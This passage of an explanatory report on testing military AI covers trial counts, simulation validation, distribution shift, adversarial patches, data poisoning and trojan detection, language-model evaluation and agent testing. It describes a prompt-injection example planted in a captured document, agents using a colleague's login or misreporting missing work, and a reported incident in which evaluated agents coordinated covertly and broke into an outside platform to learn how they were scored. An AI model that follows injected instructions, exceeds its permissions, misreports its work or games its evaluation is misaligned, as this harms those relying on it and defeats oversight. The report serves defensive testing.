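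To support a claim that the freeze rate is below 0.1 per cent, the unit needs about 2,995 flights without a freeze. The number of flights required is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many. If one freeze occurs, the unit can still support the 1 per cent claim, but it would need 473 flights in total with no further freezes.

Such a test can also fail software that meets the requirement. Software that froze on 1 flight in 200, half the rate the requirement allows, would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 flights without a freeze. The flights must also be independent. If heat causes the freezes, 299 flights in a cool month are poor evidence of how the software will perform in July.

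### Using earlier evidence and stopping early

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of trials by using what testers already know. The tester begins with a prior, an estimate of how likely each failure rate is, and updates it after each result. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the unit would need 298 flights instead of 299. If an earlier version of the software made 200 flights without a freeze and the unit counts them in full, it needs only 98 more. If it counts each as half a flight, because the developer has since changed the code, it needs 198.

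The saving depends on how relevant the earlier flights are. If the new version freezes for a reason that did not affect the old one, the 200 flights are irrelevant and the unit will stop testing too soon. Testers should therefore fix the weight they give the earlier flights before the new ones begin, and publish the result they would get without the earlier evidence.

Sequential methods save trials by letting testers stop as soon as the answer is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War. Suppose the unit wants to know whether software finds 95 per cent of vehicles or only 90. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, each time the software finds a vehicle, and by 0.05/0.10, or one half, each time it misses one. The software passes if the score reaches 32 and fails if it drops to about 0.2. With these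 limits, software that finds 90 per cent of vehicles has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, and software that finds 95 per cent has an 80 per cent chance.

A fixed test with the same risks needs about 240 independent vehicles. The sequential test needs about 150 on average if the software finds 95 per cent of vehicles, and about 70 if it finds 90 per cent, although an unlucky run can take longer than the fixed test. The tester must choose the limits beforehand, because recalculating an ordinary confidence interval after every flight, and stopping when the whole interval is above 90 per cent, will pass bad software too often. A sequential test that starts with the easy conditions may also end before it reaches the hard ones.

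### When simulated trials may count

No army unit will make 3,000 flights to test an image recogniser, so testers may want to use simulation. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) allows simulated results to replace live data in an operational test when, for example, the real threat is unavailable or a live test would be too large or dangerous. The operational test agency must first accredit the simulation, or approve it for a specific use. For programmes on the oversight list, it must do so before the runs that count towards the test, unless the operational test office grants a waiver.

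To get the simulation approved, the team first states which results it will compare and how closely the simulated and live results must match. It then chooses live tests spread across the range of conditions, predicts their results in simulation, runs them, and compares the results with the predictions. If the predictions are wrong, the team can correct the simulation, but it must check the corrected version against new live data. The manual forbids validating a simulation with the data used to build or adjust it, for the same reason that a developer should not test a model on its training images.

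The drone unit might film 60 launchers under nets and recreate the same scenes in a simulator. Suppose the software finds 57 launchers (95 per cent) in the simulated scenes but only 44 (73 per cent) in the real ones. Running 10,000 more simulated scenes would narrow the confidence interval to between 94.6 and 95.4 per cent, but the figure would still be too high for the real scenes. More runs reduce statistical error, which comes from chance, but not systematic error, which is built into the simulation. The Department of Defense distinguishes the two and requires testers to estimate both.

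Similar averages are not enough either. If the software finds 50 launchers in each set but misses different ones, the simulator probably misrepresents what makes a launcher hard to see.

Learned models make systematic error harder to notice because they may rely on details that people ignore. Suppose the simulator draws camouflage nets with a slightly more regular pattern than real nets have. If the developer trained the software on images from the same simulator, the software may have learned to look for that pattern. It would then find nearly every simulated launcher but miss many real ones. Because the simulator and the software would share the same error, success in simulation would not show that the software can find real launchers. This could easily happen. The National Academies describe a system for developing self-driving cars in which one simulation environment both creates synthetic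 data and supports training.

The unit can reduce the risk by testing on a simulator that the developer did not use, although both simulators may contain the same model of a launcher. The Department of Defense also suggests comparing the main patterns of variation in real and synthetic data, and checking whether the software relies on the same features in both. Neither check can replace live flights. The department warns that even methods designed for scarce live data cannot validate a simulation for conditions with no live data if the system's behaviour may change abruptly there.

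Simulation is easier to justify as a way to look for failures. The drone unit could run thousands of simulated scenes, find the conditions in which the software does worst, and test those in live flights. It should count simulated successes towards its total only for conditions in which live flights have already shown that the simulator is accurate.

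## Testing under changed conditions and deliberate attack

The trials described so far show how often the drone unit's software is right within its stated operating conditions. The unit also needs to know how fast performance falls when those conditions change, and how easily an opponent could make it fall. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

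An experimental US Air Force target recogniser shows how far performance can fall when conditions change. The software did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. The figures come from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, whose remarks Defense One reported in 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The article does not give the number of images or explain how the confidence figure was produced. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the figures do not show which change mattered most.

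Fielded software has had similar trouble. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Project Maven's software correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Analysts presumably do worse in bad weather too, so a fair comparison would need their accuracy on the same images.

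### Finding where performance becomes unacceptable

Testers begin by listing the changes that could occur in use. For the drone unit, these include a replacement camera, a steeper viewing angle, haze, low sun, unfamiliar terrain and new kinds of camouflage. Drone crews and intelligence staff should help write the list, because a software developer is unlikely to know that crews fly higher when they expect ground fire. Each change needs a severity scale, such as visibility in metres or the share of a vehicle that a net covers. The scale should run past the stated limits, since the aim is to find where the software fails.

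The testers then change one condition in steps while holding the others fixed, using the same vehicles in the same places if possible. Next they combine changes that are likely to occur together. These invented results show the share of military vehicles that the software finds.

| Length of vehicle in the image | Clear air | Light haze |
|---|---|---|
| 60 pixels | 96% | 94% |
| 45 pixels | 95% | 92% |
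| 30 pixels | 93% | 81% |
| 20 pixels | 85% | 60% |
| 15 pixels | 62% | 31% |

The unit requires the software to find 90 per cent of vehicles at least 30 pixels long, and its operating conditions exclude fog and low cloud but not haze. Haze alone lowers the detection rate by 2 percentage points for 60-pixel vehicles, and shrinking the vehicles to 30 pixels in clear air lowers it by 3. The software finds only 81 per cent of 30-pixel vehicles in haze and so fails, although adding the two losses would have predicted 91 per cent and a pass. The unit can either exclude haze from its operating conditions or have crews fly lower in haze, so that vehicles are at least 45 pixels long.

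Testers usually plot such results as curves, with severity along the bottom and a horizontal line at the lowest acceptable performance. They should draw the line before they see the results, and set the operating limit where the lower end of the confidence interval crosses that line. The steepness of the curve also matters, because a sudden drop leaves no margin for a crew that misjudges the haze. Testers should plot false flags on a separate curve, because their number can rise while the detection rate holds steady.

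Flying every step would be expensive, so testers can alter existing images by computer to imitate blur, haze or a different camera. The Pentagon AI office (CDAO) pays for such software through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) gives three reasons for the programme: the department's testers lack AI expertise, their tools are hard to use across different missions, and few tools reproduce realistic operating conditions. JATIC covers only model testing, beginning with image classification and object detection. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes two tools that the software company contributes. The Natural Robustness Toolkit helps testers measure the effect of ordinary changes in images, and the Explainable AI Toolkit maps which parts of an image most influenced an output. A map that highlights the field around a truck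 would show the drone unit that the model has learned the background.

*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the office behind JATIC had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Its head said that existing programmes would continue without interruption, but its website now names only two officials. Altered images are a form of simulation, so whoever supplies the tools, the unit still has to confirm its operating limits with live flights.

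### Checking confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Many recognisers attach a confidence to each flag. A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the flags marked "80 per cent" are correct. To check this, testers sort the flags into bands by stated confidence and count the correct ones in each band. In this invented example, the recogniser produces 1,000 flags on familiar terrain and 1,000 in a new region.

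| Stated confidence | Flags in each place | Correct on familiar terrain | Correct in the new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 94% | 70% |
| 75% | 300 | 76% | 52% |
| 55% | 300 | 53% | 30% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of flags in each band. It is 1.3 percentage points on familiar terrain and 24.4 in the new region. For the Air Force recogniser, the overall gap between 90 per cent confidence and 25 per cent accuracy was about 65 points.

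Developers can rescale a model's confidence to match its accuracy on a sample of images, but the correction may fail on images unlike that sample. The drone unit should therefore calculate the calibration error separately for each changed condition. Even a low error does not show that the confidence figures are useful. Software that marked every flag "60 per cent" and was right 60 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but an analyst could not use the figure to decide which flags to check first.

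A recogniser should also give a warning when it receives an image unlike anything in its training data. Testers can measure this by mixing familiar images with unfamiliar ones, such as pictures of new vehicle types, snowy scenes or images from another camera. They set the cut-off so that the warning goes off for, say, 5 per cent of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones set it off. The area under the curve, or AUC, is a measure that does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The developer must not have used the same unfamiliar images to tune the warning.

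NSCAI recommended building such checks into AI components to validate the data they receive and the data they pass on. The unit must still decide what happens after a warning. For example, it might have the software hide its flags so that the analyst goes back to searching the whole picture.

### How an opponent could attack

In an experiment for Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, a squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of a robot so that its software could learn to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, a DARPA official, described the experiment to Paul Scharre for Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security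 camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. Scharre cautioned that the result did not represent what AI could do by 2023. Eight attempts on one day are also a small sample, but the Marines needed no technical knowledge to find the weakness.

Other attacks require more preparation. An opponent with access to a sensor's data can add a pattern of noise that makes a model misclassify an image. A physical attack puts the pattern on the object itself. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA gave the example of a sticker that makes a model label a tank a school bus. Opponents can also poison training data by inserting examples that teach the model something false. Poisoning can plant a hidden trigger (a trojan or backdoor) that leaves the model working normally until a chosen signal appears. An opponent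 who steals a copy of the model can prepare any of these attacks in private.

The right test depends on how much the opponent is likely to know.

| What the opponent knows | How to test it | What the software has resisted if the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| That the unit uses some kind of recogniser | Let soldiers try to hide with ordinary materials | Improvised tricks of the kinds they tried |
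| How the software responds to different inputs | Let a red team submit a set number of images and see the outputs | Trial and error up to that number |
| The model, its training data and its defences | Give a red team everything and let it design attacks for this system | The best attacks that this team could devise in the time allowed |

The last row calls for an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the developer changes the defence, the red team must attack again with knowledge of the new version. *Obfuscated Gradients* also recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best against it. If one attack fools the software on 30 of 100 images and another on a different 30, the software withstands each attack alone on 70 images but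 both on only 40. The lower figure applies when an opponent can choose the attack to suit the vehicle.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA's programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) set out to build defences against broad classes of attack. Its budget documents described existing defences as brittle, because researchers had concentrated on individual attacks and tested their defences weakly. DARPA's *GARD*, the official programme summary, lists its public products:

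- Armory, a virtual test bed for repeatable trials of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences
- APRICOT, a set of images for measuring how well physical patches work against object detectors
- a collection of deliberately simple defences on which researchers can practise.

DARPA asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, as the programme was ending. DARPA gave some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Turek called GARD's defences state of the art, but DefenseScoop's account includes no figures for how well they withstand an attacker who knows how they work.

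Most of this research took place in laboratories or other controlled settings. DARPA's *SABER*, the summary of a later programme, states that nobody had demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown". A patch that works in a clean photograph may fail when the patch is muddy, moving and half in shadow. An opponent may also find a weakness that no laboratory has looked for. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that security work had concentrated too much on the model. An opponent could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

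DARPA's SABER programme (Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is creating a red team to attack autonomous vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could field within one to three years. The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for exercises against ground vehicles and a similar period for exercises against drones, then a final stage for writing up the methods. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the organisers will vary how much the red team knows about each system to measure how much difference that knowledge makes.

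DARPA launched SABER in March 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No SABER results appear to be public yet, so the gap between laboratory attacks and battlefield risk remains unmeasured.

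### Searching for hidden triggers

An opponent who tampered with the drone unit's training data might teach the software to ignore any vehicle that carries a certain marking. The software would still score well if none of the test vehicles carried the marking, so testers would have to look for signs of the trigger in the model itself.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether trojans can be detected in a finished model. NIST trained clean and poisoned models and kept the test models sealed. Research teams submitted detectors, which are programs that estimate how likely a model is to contain a trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis searches a model's parameters for statistical oddities. It is quick but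 becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to reconstruct the trigger, the input that activates the trojan. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

False alarms remained a problem throughout, partly because clean models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, for instance by learning the background instead of the object. An opponent could exploit an accidental weakness just as they could a planted one, so the drone unit would want to know about both, although only a planted one is evidence of sabotage.

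Reconstructed triggers could help people tell the difference, but they are often unrecognisable. One TrojAI tool was meant to make them clearer. When survey participants chose from eight descriptions, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish trigger but only 17 per cent recognised a strawberry, little better than guessing.

A detector's score also depends heavily on the trojans in the test. In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC of 1, but that round included only triggers that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less dependable triggers, the results varied widely and the worst were close to guessing. Weaker triggers made less difference in an earlier round with question-answering models, where they reduced the detectors' AUC by a median of less than 0.05. Weak triggers are a realistic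 threat, because an opponent who can show a trigger to a system many times does not need it to work every time.

Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. But Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain the model is clean. They also regard large language models as an unsolved security problem, and the evaluations did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters. A clean result from a detector is therefore useful but weak evidence. The drone unit should also ask where the developer obtained the training data and any ready-made model, and who could have altered them.

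### What a robustness score is worth

Defences against deliberate attack have a poor record. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how to circumvent thirteen published defences whose evaluations had suggested they were robust. The pattern has continued with language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many evaluations still use attacks that do not adapt to the defence, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that attackers have repeatedly broken defences that withstood a fixed set of attacks. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that robustness scores mean very little.

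This is a strong objection to scores from fixed attacks. It has much less force against the curves for haze and viewing angle, because the weather does not change in response to the software. It also does not undermine the result when a system fails a test, since one successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists. *On Adaptive Attacks* calls for a strong adaptive evaluation of each defence and does not dismiss the defences as worthless.

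The usual reply is that a system can be safe even if an opponent can fool its model. NSCAI recommended architectures that limit the consequences when a component fails. One way to do this is to use several sensors. For example, a painted pattern might hide a truck from the drone's colour camera on 60 per cent of passes, while a thermal camera misses it on 20 per cent. If the failures are unrelated, both cameras will miss the truck on only 12 per cent of passes. If the thermal camera fails only when the colour camera also fails, perhaps because a heavy net hides both shape and heat, both will miss it on 20 per cent. SABER's red team must consider several sensors for each vehicle, which should give some evidence of how often one trick defeats them all.

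Limits on how a system is used help against some attacks more than others. The drone unit does not allow anyone to report a vehicle based on the software's flag alone, so an analyst has a chance to reject a decoy. The rule is less helpful when the software misses a launcher, because there is no flag to prompt a second look. An opponent could also deploy 200 cheap decoys, and even if the analyst rejected every one, checking them would leave less time to search for real vehicles.

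The reply is therefore persuasive only if testers attack the whole arrangement, including the second sensor and the analyst. The claim should state who attacked, what they knew and how long they had. For example, the unit might report that a red team with full knowledge of the software used paint, nets and boards over two weeks to hide 12 of 40 trucks from the cameras and the analyst together. A commander can weigh that result against the consequences of missing a truck, but could not do so with only a robustness score of 70 per cent.

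## Testing language models and AI agents

The drone unit's software does one job, so the unit can define a correct answer in advance. A general-purpose language model has no fixed specification. The same model may translate a leaflet, summarise reports and draft a supply plan, and a good score on one task is weak evidence of how well it will do another. By July 2026, the Pentagon's portal for such models had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

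Answers to the same request also vary, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. The answer depends on how the user words the request and on the documents and tools connected to the model.

The model itself changes often. The Pentagon added two models to its portal on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Eleven days later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described preparations to replace one developer's models throughout the department's classified work. A rule that new models should reach users within 30 days of release leaves testers little time to repeat their tests on each one.

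### From a mission task to a score

Suppose the drone unit's brigade wants a model to read 200 overnight reports and write a one-page summary, with a source for every statement. Testers first collect real examples, perhaps the reports from 60 past nights. The sample should include nights when reports contradicted each other, nights when nothing happened, and reports in every language the brigade receives. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* warns that models can miss context and nuance, particularly outside English, and so wrongly identify people as threats.

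Several different summaries can be acceptable, so experts list the facts that any acceptable summary must contain and the mistakes it must avoid. For one night's reports, the list might have 12 facts and three likely mistakes, such as stating that a battalion moved when this was reported only as a possibility. Two analysts should write their lists separately, before anyone runs the model. If they disagree about a quarter of the facts, a model's score against either list is less reliable than it looks.

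Next, the testers settle on a fixed evaluation harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores it. They note the exact model version, the standing instructions, the documents supplied, the tools, the randomness setting and the length limits. Changing any of these can change the score, so a published result for a model on its own may not apply to the brigade's assistant.

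The testers then run each task several times. If the model invents a source in 10 per cent of runs on a task, the chance that five runs contain no invented source is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. But the testers still need new nights, however many times they repeat the same 60, just as they need more flights however many vehicles they film on each one.

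People cannot read every output, so testers often have a second language model judge the answers. The judge also needs testing. Suppose 5 per cent of the statements in a model's summaries are false, and the judge flags 80 per cent of the false statements and 5 per cent of the true ones. It would agree with human experts on 94 per cent of statements but flag 8.75 per cent as false, nearly twice the real figure.

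Testers can correct for this if experts check a random sample that includes statements the judge accepted. If *d* is the share of false statements the judge catches and *f* is the share of true ones it flags, the real error rate is (reported rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). Here that is (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 5 per cent. The correction works only while *d* and *f* stay the same, so the experts need to check a new sample when the judge or the tested model changes.

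An average score can hide rare, serious failures, so the last step is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. Any failure they find should become a new task in the regular test.

### The search for a shared harness

If each military office built all this for itself, the results would be hard to compare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Department of Defense lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method), especially for open-ended uses. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty. In February 2026, a notice for the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability* gave companies one week to send ideas for testing AI.

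A month later the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common evaluation harness and benchmarks under a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'*, 2026).

| Subject | What the harness had to do |
|---|---|
| Any supplier's model | Run it on government-defined tasks, score it and report the results |
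| People and AI | Let experts compare workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, AI alone and both together |
| Poor conditions | Simulate operational stress and failing networks in a repeatable way |
| Attack | Run hostile prompts and known patterns of attack automatically |
| New releases | Load and evaluate new models automatically, and keep monitoring them |

The harness had to work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. It also had to avoid systematically favouring any supplier or type of model, according to Peck (2026) in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*.

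ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* lists the main requirements for the benchmarks, which were a separate part of the request. Suppliers had to show how they would identify the abilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks and set fair baselines using open models. The benchmarks also had to resist gaming, such as training a model on the test questions.

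The government wanted one harness for many programmes. A common tool can standardise how testers run models and record results, but it cannot determine which facts belong in the brigade's summary. Replies were due on 24 March 2026, 13 days after the request, and no contract award appears to be public. For now, the request is good evidence of what officials thought they lacked, but it does not show that the tool works.

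A civilian platform followed in July. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST would grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train on the test questions.

### What the law requires of intelligence agencies

Since December 2025, section 6602 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 has required the head of each American intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of AI that the agency buys or builds (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2025). The evaluation must cover efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness.

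Section 6603 requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer whom the Director of National Intelligence chooses, to set testing standards in proportion to risk, including benchmarks for common uses. The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before buying them. The community's AI policies must apply, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies run on classified systems.

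Section 6603 names machine translation, object detection and object recognition as common uses. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits summarising and drafting, which are harder to score. Neither section sets a pass mark, forbids agencies from using a model that does badly, or gives a deadline for the testing standards. Section 6603 binds only the intelligence community, so it might not cover the brigade's assistant, even if an intelligence agency used the same model.

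The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* says Congress expects agencies, at a minimum, to document where training data came from when that information is readily available, keep testing in real-world conditions, state when they would retrain or retire a system, and monitor whether it achieves its mission after purchase. These four steps are more useful to a tester than the eight qualities in section 6602 because an inspector could check whether an agency had done each one.

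### Red-teaming and factual errors

The Pentagon's AI office has tried red-teaming with large groups of ordinary users. In autumn 2024 it ran an exercise on military medicine with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, using invented patients. They reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases, some related to patients' demographics, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases'* (2025).

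The figure of 800 is hard to interpret because it cannot be turned into a failure rate without the number of attempts, and several people may have found the same fault. The office also withheld the models' names to prevent bias during the evaluation, so a hospital cannot tell whether the findings apply to the model it uses. The office planned to use the findings to build benchmark datasets and a playbook for other parts of the department, and these may stay useful for longer than the count of faults. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) includes an official's prediction that the findings would play a crucial role in policy.

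Factual error is easier to measure. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes answers that contradict the documents given to a model from answers that its training data do not support. Its new tests concentrate on unsupported answers. Some tasks require short or long answers based on facts in Wikipedia. Others use questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine, to test whether the model responds that it has no information about them. A program generates new questions so that developers cannot train on them.

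GPT-4o, a model from 2024, declined about 4 per cent of the short questions and answered about 45 per cent of the rest wrongly. Newer models have replaced it, so these figures don't show how current models perform. The method is still useful, especially reporting refusals alongside errors, because a model can lower its error rate by declining every hard question. For the brigade, though, contradicting a source document is the greater danger, so its testers should check each statement in a summary against the report it cites.

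### Judgement in a simulated crisis

Commanders may also ask a model what to do. Even experts may disagree about the correct answer, so researchers have studied what models tend to recommend. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, in charge of invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, the models chose among 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models had learned this from academic writing that focuses on how wars escalate.

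Newer models behave in similar ways. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

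These percentages come from few games. Each model played each of its two rivals six times and a copy of itself once, which gives 14 results per model because the game against the copy counts twice. Even if those 14 results were independent, the 95 per cent intervals would run from about 60 to 96 per cent for Claude and from 39 to 84 per cent for GPT-5.2, so the ranking could be due to chance.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, a tester who had run only open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 cautious.

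Payne's game also shows why testers should examine individual runs. In the results, GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice and Gemini once. Gemini chose it deliberately, but both of GPT-5.2's cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with many short questions instead of long games. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model advised and, in some cases, added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

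In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat rather than use. The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again.

| Model | Escalation prompts on which all five answers agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
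|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5-300B | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |

A planner who asked DeepSeek only once might therefore receive a nuclear recommendation that the model would not repeat if asked again. Greater consistency did not always mean greater restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions but also recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

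The country being advised affected the answers more than the added sentences did. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect their real policies, since some states threaten to use nuclear weapons early and others promise not to use them first.

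An earlier test, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), suggested a different pattern. It covers force, intervention and cooperation more generally, and models made some of their most aggressive choices in the role of the United States. The two tests used different models and options, so they do not contradict each other, but a buyer could not have predicted the nuclear results from the earlier ones. Even within the nuclear benchmark, tendencies did not carry over from one topic to another. Gemini avoided escalation more often than any other model, yet refused to cooperate on arms control in 69 per cent of its answers.

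Neither nuclear study tested people on the same questions, so neither shows that a model's advice is worse than a person's. Multiple-choice questions also leave out options that a real adviser would raise. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, the models chose it 14 times out of 24, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Developers have since released newer versions of several of these models.

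*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. The studies support that conclusion. They can show that a model is too erratic for a role, but if a model behaves calmly, that result applies only to the scenarios, wording and model version that the researchers tested. A headquarters that wants to use an AI assistant for planning would have to test it with the headquarters' own instructions and documents, on the kinds of decision it expects to face.

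### Testing agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. The brigade might let its assistant search the archive, open attachments and save the summary in a shared folder. The assistant can then act on a wrong answer, so testers have to examine what it did as well as what it wrote.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. An opponent who expects the brigade to capture a document could add a line instructing the assistant to leave out all reports about a certain bridge. Testers can plant such lines in 100 documents and count how often the agent follows them. They should also count how often it still completes its proper task, because an agent that ignored every attachment would resist every injection but be useless. As with attacks on image recognisers, the red team must be able to see how the defence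 works and try again.

The brigade should separately test whether the agent stays within its permissions. It should give the agent only the access it needs, record every action, and leave decoy files and passwords where the agent could find them but has no reason to use them. The most informative tests block the permitted route, for example by removing a report the agent needs for a summary. A good agent stops and tells someone, but another might use a colleague's login, or write the summary without the report and not mention that it was missing. Testers should inspect the folder and the activity log, because the agent may misreport what it did.

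Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time and never catches its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step task without error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). The real figure may be higher, because agents sometimes catch their mistakes, or lower, if an early error causes mistakes in every later step. Testers therefore have to run the whole task, with interruptions such as a lost network connection, and record how often a person has to step in.

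### Containing the test itself

A capable AI agent may be able to escape the environment in which it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

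The incident damaged an outside company, which is reason enough to contain such tests. It also undermines the evaluation, because agents that learn how a test is scored can aim for the score instead of the task. Testers who treat 1,200 runs as separate trials will overstate their evidence if the agents shared information.

A test environment needs protection from the agents inside it. Testers should cut off outside networks unless the task requires them, keep scoring software and answers on separate machines, and prevent agents from communicating with each other unless teamwork is part of the test. They also need live monitoring and a way to stop every run at once. A red team should try to break out of the environment before the evaluation begins. These precautions matter even more on a classified network, where an escaped agent could reach secret files.

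### When a model recognises the test

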